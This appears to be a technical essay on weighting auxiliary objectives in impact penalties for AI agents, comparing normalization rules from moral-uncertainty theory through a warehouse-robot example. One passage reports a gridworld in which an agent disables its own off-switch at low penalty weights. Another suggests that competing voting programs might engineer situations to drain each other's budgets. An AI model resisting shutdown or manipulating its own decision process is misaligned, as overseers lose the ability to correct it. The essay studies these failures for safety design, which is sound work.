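Calculating the lottery also takes more work if it covers whole policies. With 30 auxiliary objectives, the agent would have to learn the value of each one under the best policy for each of the other 29, which means 870 additional value functions.

### A fixed amount of a resource

Both of Armstrong's references involve handing over complete control, which rarely happens. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested giving one dollar the same value under every theory, so that behaviour would not depend on extremely remote possibilities. The commenter also raised the main objection, that the rule could give pathological answers for theories under which dollars don't matter. If an extra dollar has almost no value under a theory, dividing by that value makes the values of everything else that matters under the theory enormous. The suggested remedy was to replace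 the dollar with a broad basket of resources, such as a small share of everything one owns.

Armstrong replied that the value of a dollar depends only on a utility function's local properties, so two very similar functions could get very different weights. The commenter answered that most decisions concern local changes anyway, and that diminishing returns connect the local value of money to its overall value.

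The commenter later found a worse problem, a sign error in the original reasoning. Under this rule, making a theory better off raises its weight instead of lowering it. Suppose two theories each value the money spent on them logarithmically, with credences of 60 and 40 per cent, and an agent starts by spending $50 on each. The value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, so each theory's weight is proportional to its credence times its current budget. The agent therefore moves to a split of $60 and $40. If it keeps recalculating the weights, the split becomes about $69 and $31, then $77 and $23, and the less credible theory eventually gets nothing. The commenter still thought the rule was reasonable for learning someone's values, but not for moral uncertainty.

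The original objection is more serious for a penalty. The commenter was not very worried about giving a high weight to a theory with nothing to gain from resources, because such a theory would lead to few requests for them. In a penalty, however, an auxiliary objective with an enormous weight can block every action that affects it. If the resource is one watt-hour, the divisor is zero for the robot's aisle and glass objectives, much as it would be if a designer applied the mild-action divisor to each objective separately.

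A basket works better. Suppose it contains 1 per cent of everything in the warehouse, which is a tenth of an aisle, 9 watt-hours and a tenth of a crate of glass. In these units, the penalty is 11.1 for the detour, 61.1 for pushing a crate and 20.6 for the shortcut. A different percentage would multiply every penalty by the same factor, which adjusting λ can offset.

### Dividing by each objective's no-op value

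The simplest way to get the same proportions is to divide each change by that objective's own no-op value:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| / Qᵢ(s, no-op)

Each term is the fraction of an objective's attainable value that the action adds or removes. The robot's penalties are the same as they would be if each objective were scaled from zero to its no-op value, and the detour has the lowest penalty, 0.111. The rule needs no extra computation because the agent already has the no-op values, and it doesn't depend on which other options are available.

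Unlike the common divisor, this rule gives the same result when the unit of a single objective changes. In kilowatt-hours, the detour uses 0.1 of 0.9, which is still 0.111. But the result does change when an objective's zero point moves. Suppose the designer tells the robot to keep a reserve of 500 watt-hours and counts only the charge above it. The no-op value of energy falls from 900 to 400, although every route uses as much energy as before.

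| Route | Zero at an empty battery | Zero at the 500 Wh reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.111 | 0.250 |
| Push a crate | 0.611 | 0.625 |
| Shortcut past the glass | 0.206 | 0.213 |

The robot now goes past the glass, as it would with any reserve above 425 watt-hours. If the designer instead scores the glass objective as minus the number of crates broken, its no-op value is zero and the penalty is undefined.

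Turner and colleagues require positive rewards for their no-op total. That requirement would also prevent division by zero here, but it doesn't determine where a reward's zero point should be. For example, adding 1 to a reward between 0 and 1 keeps it positive but at least doubles the objective's no-op value, so the objective's weight falls by at least half.

Dividing by the no-op value means dividing by the gap between doing nothing and whichever outcome scores zero. A designer can repair the rule by choosing that outcome explicitly, for example a warehouse with every aisle blocked, the battery flat and all the glass smashed. The gaps are then 10 aisles, 900 watt-hours and 10 crates, wherever each scale puts its zero. The basket of resources also avoids this problem, because 1 per cent of the battery's charge is 9 watt-hours with or without a reserve.

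For very capable agents, Turner has proposed dividing by a different gap, the best attainable value minus the no-op's value, which is what the agent loses by doing nothing. Dividing by the no-op value alone makes the penalty shrink as an agent becomes more powerful, even though its last gains in power may be the most dangerous. In a gridworld with an off-switch, an agent with the new divisor disabled the switch only at a λ of 0.125 or below, while the earlier model-free version did so at any λ up to 1. The new version also used the task reward as its only objective and stopped penalizing losses, so the divisor may not explain the whole difference. For the warehouse robot's three objectives, doing nothing is best, so the gap is zero. Turner says the agent should do nothing in that case, which means the parcel would never arrive.

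### Comparisons that people can make

Every rule so far imposes a scale. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish three purposes such a rule might have: to describe how theories really compare, to deliberately override the real comparison for fairness, or to supply a scale where no real comparison exists. Their example of overriding is a person whose preferences are so strong that society scales them down to stop one individual from deciding everything. Overriding has little appeal for a penalty when the designer already knows how the objectives compare.

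Some philosophers think that real comparisons between moral theories are more common than sceptics allow. Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, argues that theories that share strong enough principles can often be compared precisely and quantitatively. The doctor Susan's two views about chimpanzees are a plausible example, since both value the human patient's welfare identically. If Tarsney is right, the fact that some very different theories seem incomparable is not a general argument against hedging between theories.

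Stefan Riedener gives a constructivist account of such comparisons, on which they result from ideal deliberation about what one ought to do given one's moral uncertainty. This deliberation is governed by norms for forming beliefs, and the comparisons don't exist independently of morally uncertain people. One first works out what to do, and that determines how much a broken promise under one theory weighs against a lost life under another. Riedener argues that this account requires fewer metaphysical commitments than some rival accounts.

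A designer who followed this approach would start by judging what the robot should do. Suppose a blocked aisle is as bad as using A watt-hours and a broken crate is as bad as using G. If the robot should take the detour instead of pushing a crate, then 100 must be less than 6A + 10, so A is above 15. If it should also take the detour instead of the shortcut, then 100 must be less than A + G + 5, so A + G is above 95. Mean-max implies an A of 16.4 and a G of 115, and dividing by the no-op values implies 90 for both, so both methods satisfy these two judgements. But if the designer also thinks the robot should use 60 watt-hours to keep one aisle open, A is above 60, which rules out mean-max and also range normalization, which implies an A of 16.7.

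The answers may conflict. Someone who would use 60 watt-hours to save one aisle might refuse to use 360 to save six, although the penalty treats the two trades alike. The designer would then have to revise a judgement or give up a penalty that grows in proportion to the number of aisles. Exchange rates set this way still hold when the unit or zero point changes, because they compare actual losses. For example, 90 watt-hours for an aisle becomes 0.09 kilowatt-hours.

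For a list of 30 objectives, the designer needs 29 such exchange rates, plus λ. That may be manageable for aisles, batteries and glass. It is impractical for Turner and colleagues' random reward functions, but people have no real views on how those compare, so a statistical rule would not override any. On a mixed list, a designer could elicit exchange rates for the objectives people understand and use a statistical rule for the rest, but would still have to make at least one judgement about how much weight the random group should get relative to the others.

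## The case for combining objectives without adding them on a common scale

Every rule so far puts the objectives on one scale and adds them up. Any such scale implies exchange rates, such as 90 watt-hours for an aisle, that the designer may have no reason to accept. A weighted sum also keeps those rates fixed, so losing the last open aisle adds no more to the penalty than losing the first. Several other methods avoid the weighted sum, and some give the same answer whatever units the designer uses.

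### Nash's bargaining solution

The best-known of these methods comes from the theory of bargaining. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should agree on when they could gain by cooperating in more than one way. Nash sets each person's utility to zero if they fail to cooperate, so only the unit of each utility function remains arbitrary. The solution is the available outcome with the largest product of the two utilities.

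In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which would raise the sum from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56. If Jack's utilities were multiplied by ten, the sum would be largest when Jack got everything except perhaps the pen. The original trade would still give the largest product, because every product would also be multiplied by ten.

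Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, sets out the four conditions behind this result, the first more explicitly than Nash did:

- Changing either person's unit doesn't change which outcome is the solution.
- Removing outcomes other than the solution doesn't change it either.
- If the situation is symmetric between the two people, they gain equally.
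- No available outcome is better for one person and at least as good for the other.

Only the product rule satisfies all four. To prove this, Nash chooses units that put the outcome with the largest product at (1, 1). No available outcome can then have a sum above 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the outcomes therefore fit inside a symmetric square with one edge along the line where the sum is 2. If every point in the square were available, the last two conditions would select (1, 1). By the second condition, (1, 1) is still the solution when we remove the points that aren't available. Roth notes that the argument also works for more than two people, so it would cover 30 objectives too.

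The third condition, like anonymity in relative utilitarianism, requires equal treatment. Nash justifies it by assuming the two people are equally skilled at bargaining, but that assumption gives a designer no reason to treat glass and battery charge alike.

The zero point also matters. *Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) argues that we may multiply a utility function by a constant here but may not add a constant to it. If we added 10 to all of Jack's utilities, the trade in which Bill keeps the ball would have a higher product (14 × 14 = 196) than Nash's trade (12 × 15 = 180). Nash can set the zero at the outcome where the two fail to cooperate, because that outcome is definite.

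### From a product to a logarithmic penalty

A product of changes would not work as a penalty, because it is zero whenever one objective is untouched. For the warehouse robot, the product is 0 × 100 × 0 = 0 for the detour, 6 × 10 × 0 = 0 for pushing a crate and 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 for the shortcut. The robot could block every aisle and drain the battery without penalty as long as the glass stayed intact. Zero is the best possible score in a penalty, whereas in bargaining a product of zero means that somebody gains nothing from the deal.

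A better approach is to multiply the attainable values themselves. The product is 10 × 900 × 10 = 90,000 for the no-op, 80,000 for the detour, 35,600 for pushing a crate and 72,495 for the shortcut. Changing a unit multiplies all four products by the same number, so the ratio of an action's product to the no-op's stays the same. Taking the logarithm of that ratio turns it into a sum with one term for each objective. A gain on one objective could still cancel a loss on another, so the penalty takes the absolute value of each term:

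Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |log(Qᵢ(s, a) / Qᵢ(s, no-op))|

With natural logarithms, the penalties are 0.118 for the detour, 0.927 for pushing a crate and 0.216 for the shortcut, whether energy is measured in watt-hours or kilowatt-hours. This method adapts Nash's idea, but his proof doesn't cover it because the proof concerns gains rather than absolute changes.

For small changes, the logarithmic penalty gives almost the same result as dividing each change by the objective's no-op value. The difference grows with larger changes. Losing six of ten aisles adds 0.916 to the logarithmic penalty instead of 0.6, and the penalty grows without limit as the number of open aisles approaches zero. Halving an attainable value counts as much as doubling it.

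The logarithmic penalty is also the same whether damage is gradual or sudden. Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the no-op value falls as damage accumulates. If the robot blocks six aisles one at a time, dividing each loss by the current no-op value gives a total penalty of 0.85, compared with 0.6 for blocking them all at once. The logarithmic penalty for the aisles is 0.916 in both cases.

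This penalty still implies an exchange rate between objectives, but the rate depends on how much of each is left. With 900 watt-hours in the battery, losing one of ten aisles counts as much as losing 90 watt-hours, and losing one of two aisles counts as much as losing 450. This addresses the complaint about the last open aisle. The rates may still be wrong, because the rule counts a 10 per cent loss equally for every objective.

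The rule also needs a meaningful zero for each objective. If the designer counts only the charge above a 500 watt-hour reserve, the penalty rises to 0.288 for the detour but only to 0.223 for the shortcut, so the robot breaks the glass. If an attainable value can be negative, its logarithm may be undefined. In most of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, finishing the task reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the logarithmic penalty for finishing would be infinite and the agent would not finish at any positive λ. A designer could prevent this by adding a small constant to every attainable value, but the constant would have a unit, so adding 1 to everything would add one aisle to one objective and one watt-hour to another.

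### Giving each theory a voting budget

Ecoffet and Lehman's method, Nash voting, avoids the need for both a zero and a unit. A separate learning program represents each moral theory. At every step, each program casts votes of any size for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. Votes use up a budget, which is the same for every theory and has to last the whole episode. Multiplying a theory's values by ten doesn't change which votes serve it best, so the theory gains no influence. The method is named after Nash equilibrium, in which no participant could do better by changing only its own strategy, rather than the Nash bargaining solution.

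Each theory's credence multiplies its votes rather than its budget, because scaling the budgets can change the result when a theory is split into variants. Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate this with a version in which a vote of size v uses v² of the budget. Suppose utilitarianism has 60 per cent credence and deontology 40 per cent, and each budget equals the theory's credence. Utilitarianism can then cast a vote of √0.6, or 0.77, against deontology's √0.4, or 0.63. If deontology is split into two variants that have 20 per cent credence each and recommend the same thing as before, their votes total 2√0.2, or 0.89, and deontology wins.

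The trolley gridworlds exposed two flaws in Nash voting. One appeared in the classic version, where the theory with more credence always won, no matter how many people the trolley threatened, up to ten. Each episode has only one decision, so leftover voting budget has no later use. Each program therefore puts its whole budget on its top-ranked option, even if little is at stake under its theory.

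The other flaw appeared when there were three options.

| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, so that it hits X people | −X | 0 |

When X is large, diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise because it avoids the worst result under each theory. Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts, because the program with more credence could predict its opponent's votes and outvote them, so it did not need to compromise.

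Both flaws became less severe when the programs had less information about what was coming. In one experiment, the agent faced two trolley problems in a row on a single vote budget, and the number of people at risk in the second was unknown during the first. The programs then saved votes when the first problem had low stakes. In another, each program trained against an opponent that might represent utilitarianism, deontology or a version of deontology with altered preferences, and the agent sometimes chose the compromise in later tests. These results are rather weak evidence, because each comes from a single training run and the training was often unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest, but did not test, that one program might create high-stakes situations to make the others use up their votes.

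Variance normalization had neither flaw, but the disastrous extra option changed its choices and not those of Nash voting. Following a theory picked at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, would be simpler but would also rule out compromise, even on an option worth 99 out of 100 to both theories. If the agent repeats the draw often enough, it will eventually follow a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent, even one that favours shutting down the internet forever.

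A designer could adapt Nash voting to a penalty by giving each auxiliary objective a budget of votes against actions that change its attainable value. The first flaw would be serious here, because even if the robot's last decision in an episode could lose at most one watt-hour, the energy program would cast all its remaining votes against that loss. The designer would also have to train 30 competing programs for 30 objectives and still decide how much a vote should count against the task reward.

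### Penalizing only the worst-hit objective

Instead of adding the changes, the penalty can equal the largest single change, as Armstrong and Levinstein propose. This protects against an action that is disastrous for one objective but harmless for the other 29. Averaging the changes could make the penalty for such an action too small.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) compares this approach with others for an agent that considers agents that will act after it. In one of the paper's gridworlds, each agent plays with a doll and leaves it somewhere for the next, and every step an agent takes towards the doll reduces its reward by 1. An agent that considers the others' average reward leaves the doll close to most of them. One that considers only the worst case leaves it where the longest walk to it is as short as possible. An agent that gets no credit for improvements,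 but loses reward for making things worse, puts the doll back where it was, because any move would harm somebody.

The worst case is easy to identify in this example because everyone's loss is a number of steps. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may have very different scales, and that it may be hard to find weights to correct for this. The warehouse robot shows how much depends on the scale:

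| Scale | Detour | Push a crate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values, energy in Wh | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Raw values, energy in kWh | 0.1 | 6 | 1 |
| Divided by range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divided by no-op value | 0.111 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If the penalty counts only the worst-hit objective, all three routes tie after range normalization, because each is the worst option for one objective. Dividing by no-op values favours the shortcut, although the sum of the same fractions favoured the detour. The shortcut blocks a tenth of the aisles and breaks a tenth of the glass, but the penalty counts only one of these losses. For the same reason, after using 11 per cent of the battery on the detour, the robot could also block an aisle and break a crate of glass without increasing the penalty.

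A long list of objectives can also paralyze an agent. In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) point out that every available action may harm some objective, so an agent that looks only at the worst result will do nothing. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help whenever its rule vetoes an action that a plain sum would have chosen and it has no other usable plan.

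### Setting a separate limit for each objective

A designer can avoid comparing objectives by giving each one its own limit. The robot might have to keep at least nine aisles open, at least 700 watt-hours in its battery and all ten crates of glass intact. The detour meets all three limits, but pushing a crate blocks too many aisles and the shortcut breaks a crate. Changing an objective's unit or zero point makes no difference if the designer converts the limit too. For objectives that people understand, this may be the easiest method to justify, because it is simpler to decide that no glass should break than to decide how many watt-hours the glass is worth.

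However, the designer has to choose a limit for every objective, and nobody could do that sensibly for a random reward function. Applying the same percentage limit to all of them would reintroduce the worst-hit rule and its need for a meaningful zero. A limit of 15 per cent would allow both the detour and the shortcut. Limits also treat all results on the same side of them as equal, so the robot has no reason to finish with 900 watt-hours instead of 701. If no action satisfies every limit, the designer needs another rule for choosing which to break.

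Smith and colleagues tested an existing method that first raises a safety objective to a threshold and then maximizes performance. They argue that a designer may not know the right threshold in advance, and that concern for an objective should usually fade gradually instead of vanishing once the objective reaches a threshold.

### Making large losses count for more

Their alternative applies a concave curve to each objective's value before adding. A curve of this kind rises more and more slowly, so a loss matters more than a gain of the same size, and a large loss matters more than several small ones. Their most successful version is

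f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

A gain of 2 counts as 1.10, and a loss of 2 counts as −6.39. Counting losses more heavily is meant to protect the worst-off objective without ignoring the others.

Smith and colleagues compared this curve with a plain sum and with the limit-based method in four gridworlds, each with one performance objective and one safety objective. In two of them, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop them. Dropped bottles break in one, but the agent can pick them up again in the other. In the third, the agent should close doors behind it, and in the fourth, Sokoban, it should avoid pushing a box into a corner. The table gives average scores over 5,000 episodes of learning, repeated 100 times.

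| Gridworld | Plain sum | Limit on the safety objective | Concave curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 |

The curve did best in two gridworlds and badly in Sokoban. Its advantage over the limit came from making fewer mistakes during learning, and the two methods performed almost equally well afterwards. Those mistakes still matter if an agent learns in the real world. The advantage with breakable bottles disappeared when the researchers applied the curve to individual rewards instead of Q-values. The score itself was a weighted sum that counted one unit of safety as 10 to 50 units of performance, depending on the gridworld.

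The results also depended heavily on scale. Multiplying the safety objective by ten raised the curve's Sokoban score from −10.29 to 10.92. Multiplying it by 100 lowered the curve's breakable-bottles score from 6.54 to −3.49, while the plain sum's score rose to 6.05. Smith and colleagues designed their curves for values between about −3 and 3, but the gridworlds produced a much wider range. They suggest dividing each objective by its average distance from zero, so that this average becomes 1. If zero stands for doing nothing, the voting-power argument gives the same divisor when adapted to a penalty.

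An exponential curve can make a poor choice of units far worse. If we apply e^d − 1 to each of the robot's losses d, measured in watt-hours, aisles and crates, the detour's penalty is about 10⁴¹ times the shortcut's, compared with 14 times in a plain sum. If we measure energy in kilowatt-hours instead, the detour's penalty is about a thirtieth of the shortcut's. The curve therefore can't replace normalization, which has to come first.

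Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tried a similar idea on Gemma 2B, a small language model. They trained it on one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. In the transformed version, harmlessness scores below zero counted double and scores above zero had logarithmically diminishing returns. A larger model compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum of the rewards. Leaving out ties, it chose the new model's answers 75 per cent of the time for harmlessness and 52 per cent for helpfulness.

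Most of the benefit seems to come from the extra weight on bad scores. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues kept the doubling but removed the diminishing returns, the new model won 65 per cent of the comparisons for harmlessness and 60 per cent for helpfulness. When they kept only the diminishing returns, it won 7 per cent for helpfulness, because it often avoided answering. The plain sum in these comparisons weighted both rewards equally, so a sum with more weight on harmlessness might have achieved some of the gain. The threshold at which scores start to count double is also hard to interpret, and has to be chosen, because a reward model trained only on which of two answers people prefer has no natural zero.

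These curves reward gains, but attainable utility preservation penalizes them. To use a curve in a penalty, a designer could apply it to the size of each change, so that large changes in either direction count disproportionately. Neither group tested this.

### When there are only rankings

All these methods except limits assume that each objective comes with magnitudes. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, by Carr, considers moral theories that only rank options, and so have no magnitudes to scale or add. Carr calls putting two sets of magnitudes on one scale the easy problem.

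One response is to invent magnitudes by counting positions in the ranking, as in the Borda count, a voting method that Ecoffet and Lehman mention. Carr objects that this attributes precise magnitudes to theories that have none. But using only rankings for every theory discards information that some theories treat as important. For the robot, we could count how many options are better than each route on each objective, and use the total as the penalty. The penalty is then 3 for the detour, 5 for pushing a crate and 6 for the shortcut. But this means blocking one aisle adds 2 to the penalty, while blocking six adds only 3.

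Carr doubts that many credible theories lack magnitudes. Suppose someone can donate $5,000 to a malaria charity, donate $4,999, or bomb a school. A theory that only ranks options could put the bombing last, but it couldn't imply that bombing is much worse than giving a dollar less. Carr finds it more plausible that some theories have imprecise magnitudes, which we can represent with a range of numbers.

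When theories each allow more than one set of numbers, we have to pair a set from one theory with a set from another to calculate expected choice-worthiness. In Carr's example, two theories have equal credence and each has two acceptable sets. One way of pairing them gives option A expected values of 4.5 and 0, and option B values of 1 and 2, so each option is best in one case. The other way gives A values of 2.5 and 2, and B 1.5 both times, so A is always best. Neither theory provides a reason for choosing one way over the other. Allowing every pairing avoids an arbitrary choice, but it can hide the fact that one theory definitely assigns an option more value than another theory does.

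Imprecise exchange rates can still be enough to choose an action. Suppose the robot's designer can say only that a blocked aisle is as bad as losing between 20 and 200 watt-hours, and a broken crate of glass as bad as losing between 100 and 500. The detour uses 100 watt-hours. Pushing a crate is as bad as losing at least 130 watt-hours, and taking the shortcut is as bad as losing at least 125, so the detour is best at every exchange rate the designer considers possible.

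## How the choice of options, states and times sets the weights

Without even rough exchange rates, a designer has to scale the objectives using their own numbers and decide which numbers to include. A range or variance depends on the set of options used to calculate it. For the warehouse robot, the ranges so far came from the four options it had at one moment. If the robot had been somewhere else, or had one more option, the same rule could have given the objectives different weights.

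### One decision or every decision

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* borrows two terms from Amartya Sen. Narrow normalization rescales each theory afresh for every decision, using only the options available in it. Lockhart's principle works this way. Broad normalization gives each theory a single scale for all decisions. In the version that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer, one finds the range or variance within every set of options the decision-maker might face, then averages the results, weighting each by the probability of facing that set. For an auxiliary objective, the broad range is

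Rangeᵢ = Σₛ P(s) × Rangeᵢ(s)

where P(s) is the probability of state s.

Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in a small room, where it can use up to 1 watt-hour of energy, or a large room, where it can use up to 100. Under narrow range normalization, the most wasteful action in either room adds 1 to the penalty. Broad normalization uses a range of 50.5 watt-hours for both rooms, so the same two actions add 0.02 and 1.98. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the main reason to prefer broad normalization is that it can reflect high stakes in this way.

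Some current methods for training language models rescale rewards over a narrow set of answers. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains a model to improve molecules in several respects at once, rescales each reward within a group of answers to one prompt, much as *GDPO* does. If a group consists of two answers with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, their scores become almost exactly −1 and 1, as they would if the rewards had been 0 and 1.

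Narrow normalization also makes the weights depend on how finely the designer divides time. Suppose the robot makes a journey of ten steps, using 10 watt-hours at each step when it could have used none, and blocks one aisle. The energy range at each step is 10, so energy adds 1 to the penalty per step and 10 in total, while the blocked aisle adds 1. If the designer makes each step half as long, the journey has twenty steps of 5 watt-hours, so energy adds 20 and the aisle still adds 1. With a broad range averaged over the steps of the journey, both totals double, from 10 to 20, and the designer can correct this by halving λ.

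### Cycles

With only two options, every narrow statistical method picks the option with more credence behind it, as variance normalization did in Gustafsson's example. An appendix to MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's article uses three theories to show the consequences.

| Option | Theory R (credence 0.4) | Theory S (0.3) | Theory T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
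| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In a choice between A and B, theories with a combined credence of 0.7 favour B. Between B and C, theories with a combined credence of 0.7 favour C. Between C and A, theories with a combined credence of 0.6 favour A. The method therefore recommends B over A, C over B, and A over C. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this cycle against narrow normalization, though not as a decisive objection.

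A penalty can produce a cycle too, even though the no-op is always available as a third option. Suppose the robot sometimes has to choose between two of these routes:

| Route | Aisles blocked | Energy used (Wh) | Glass crates broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 30 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 20 | 3 |

If X and Y are open, the ranges are 3 aisles, 30 watt-hours and 2 crates. The penalty is 2.33 for X and 2.17 for Y, so the robot takes Y. If Y and Z are open, the ranges change and the penalty is 2.33 for Y and 2.17 for Z, so the robot takes Z. If Z and X are open, the penalty is 2.33 for Z and 2.17 for X, so the robot takes X and its choices form a cycle. Fixed exchange rates between aisles, watt-hours and crates could not produce this cycle, because a fixed weighted sum puts the routes in a single order. A broad scale fixes the exchange rates, so it prevents the cycle.

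### What a broad scale requires

To use a broad scale, somebody has to assign a probability to every set of options the agent might face. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord admit that people will often have little idea where an option lies among all possible options. They reply that they are offering a standard for what is right, not a procedure for making decisions. That doesn't help a designer, whose agent has to calculate the divisor.

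The probabilities can change the weights a great deal. If the robot spends 99 per cent of its time in the small room, the broad range for energy falls from 50.5 watt-hours to 1.99, and energy gets about 25 times as much weight.

The robot could update these probabilities as it learns about the building. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise against the equivalent for people, because every discovery would then change how the theories compare. Someone might have to choose an option knowing that, once they had chosen it, they would wish they had chosen another. To avoid this, MacAskill and his colleagues fix the probabilities before any evidence comes in, which is the feature Gustafsson finds implausible.

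Andrew Sepielli suggested using the set of all conceivable options instead. But on many moral views, the value of an option depends on what else one could have done, so the option has no single value to include. Similarly, a robot's action, such as "turn left", has no attainable value apart from the state in which the robot takes it.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* uses the agent's deterministic policies, each of which specifies one action for every state. Even small environments have a huge number of these. The gridworld with an off-switch has about 19 states and five actions, so it has about 5¹⁹ (19 trillion) policies.

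For ranges, this approach often agrees with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. If the agent's choices don't affect which states it encounters, the best policy takes the best action everywhere and the worst policy takes the worst, so the gap between them is the average range. For variances the two approaches differ, and this approach avoids one of Armstrong's objections. The variance across policies halved when the delivery note in an empty warehouse could be in blue or black ink. Averaging the variances within each situation prevents this. An empty warehouse with a probability of one half contributes σ²/2 to the average, and splitting it into equally likely blue and black versions gives the same total, σ²/4 + σ²/4. Duplicate options would still change the result, because they alter the variance within a situation.

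### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's impossibility theorem helps explain why both approaches have faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out five conditions for a method that turns people's rankings of a fixed list of options into a ranking for society:

- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, which may contain ties but not cycles.
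- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- There is no dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences society always shares.
- Society's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. His theorem concerns rankings, but Sen showed in 1970 that the same impossibility holds for magnitudes, such as those of auxiliary objectives, if each scale's unit and zero are arbitrary. So any normalization that uses only each theory's own numbers must violate at least one condition. Narrow normalization, applied to one pair of options at a time, amounts to majority voting weighted by credence, which satisfies independence but produces cycles. Broad normalization avoids cycles but violates independence.

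Arrow's independence condition concerns changes in preferences over a fixed list of options, but it is easily confused with a rule about adding or removing options. Arrow supported it with the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in, where the list of available candidates changes while people's preferences presumably stay the same. A broad scale calculated from a fixed set doesn't change when today's options do, so it satisfies the rule about adding and removing, but it still violates Arrow's condition because an objective's weight depends on the values it assigns to everything else in the set.

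A designer can avoid the theorem by supplying exchange rates, since the objectives' units are then no longer arbitrary. Another way to avoid it is to use objectives with a meaningful zero. For example, the logarithmic penalty compares two actions using only their attainable values and those of the no-op.

### An option that nobody chooses

Ecoffet and Lehman use the version of independence that concerns adding options. They use the name "variance voting" for normalizing values by variance and then adding them up, weighted by credence. This method satisfies the unanimity condition because it is a weighted sum with positive weights. They use a version of the trolley problem to show that it fails independence when the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" that harms a large number of people.

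| Theory | Divert the trolley | Do nothing, so that it hits X people | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Both theories rank doomsday last, and the agent never chooses it. But when doomsday was available, the agent did nothing in many situations where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley.

A simplified version with one state and five people at risk shows why. Without doomsday, utilitarianism assigns −1 to diverting and −5 to doing nothing, with a standard deviation of 2. Deontology assigns −1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After normalization, the gap between the two options is 2 for both theories. It would also be 2 with fifty people at risk, so the number of people at risk no longer affects the choice, and the theory with more credence determines it.

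Adding doomsday raises the standard deviations to about 140 for utilitarianism and 4.5 for deontology. The gap between diverting and doing nothing shrinks to 0.029 for utilitarianism and 0.222 for deontology, so deontology's gap is now nearly eight times as large. The agent now diverts the trolley only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 89 per cent, up from 50 per cent.

Ecoffet and Lehman's method averages the variance over states, so it takes account of the stakes. In their training, the number of people at risk was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10. If we average the variance over that range in the simplified decision, the threshold without doomsday is 57 per cent for five people and 37 per cent for ten. Doomsday still raises these thresholds, to 89 and 78 per cent if it is available in every state. Even if it were available in only one state in a hundred, the threshold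 for five people would be 84 per cent in the other states, because variance squares the enormous differences that doomsday creates.

The warehouse robot has a similar problem. Suppose it can also topple the glass stack, which would leave 4 open aisles, 890 watt-hours and no intact crates. The table gives the penalties for its three original routes before and after the designer adds this option.

| Route | Range, before | Range, after | Variance, before | Variance, after | Divided by no-op value, before and after |
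|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 1 | 1 | 2.42 | 2.65 | 0.111 |
| Push a crate | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.65 | 2.41 | 0.611 |
| Shortcut past the glass | 1.217 | 0.317 | 2.83 | 0.74 | 0.206 |

Under range normalization, toppling the stack has a penalty of 2.1, so the robot doesn't do it. But having the option raises the range for glass from 1 crate to 10, so one broken crate now counts as much as 10 watt-hours instead of 100. The shortcut goes from the highest penalty to the lowest, so the robot takes it and breaks a crate. Variance normalization gives the same result. The added option doesn't affect dividing by no-op values.

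The example also violates Arrow's own condition. If toppling the stack broke only one crate, the robot would have the same number of options, but the range for glass would still be 1 and the robot would take the detour.

Range normalization now compares glass losses with a total loss, but still compares energy losses with a detour that uses a ninth of the battery. The new glass scale can be defended on its own, since losing one crate is minor compared with losing all ten, and dividing by no-op values also counts one crate as a tenth of the glass. But if the robot could also drain the battery and block every aisle, the ranges would be 900 watt-hours, 10 aisles and 10 crates, and the detour would have the lowest penalty again. A designer who takes ranges from a list of options should therefore check that the list contains a comparably bad outcome for every objective.

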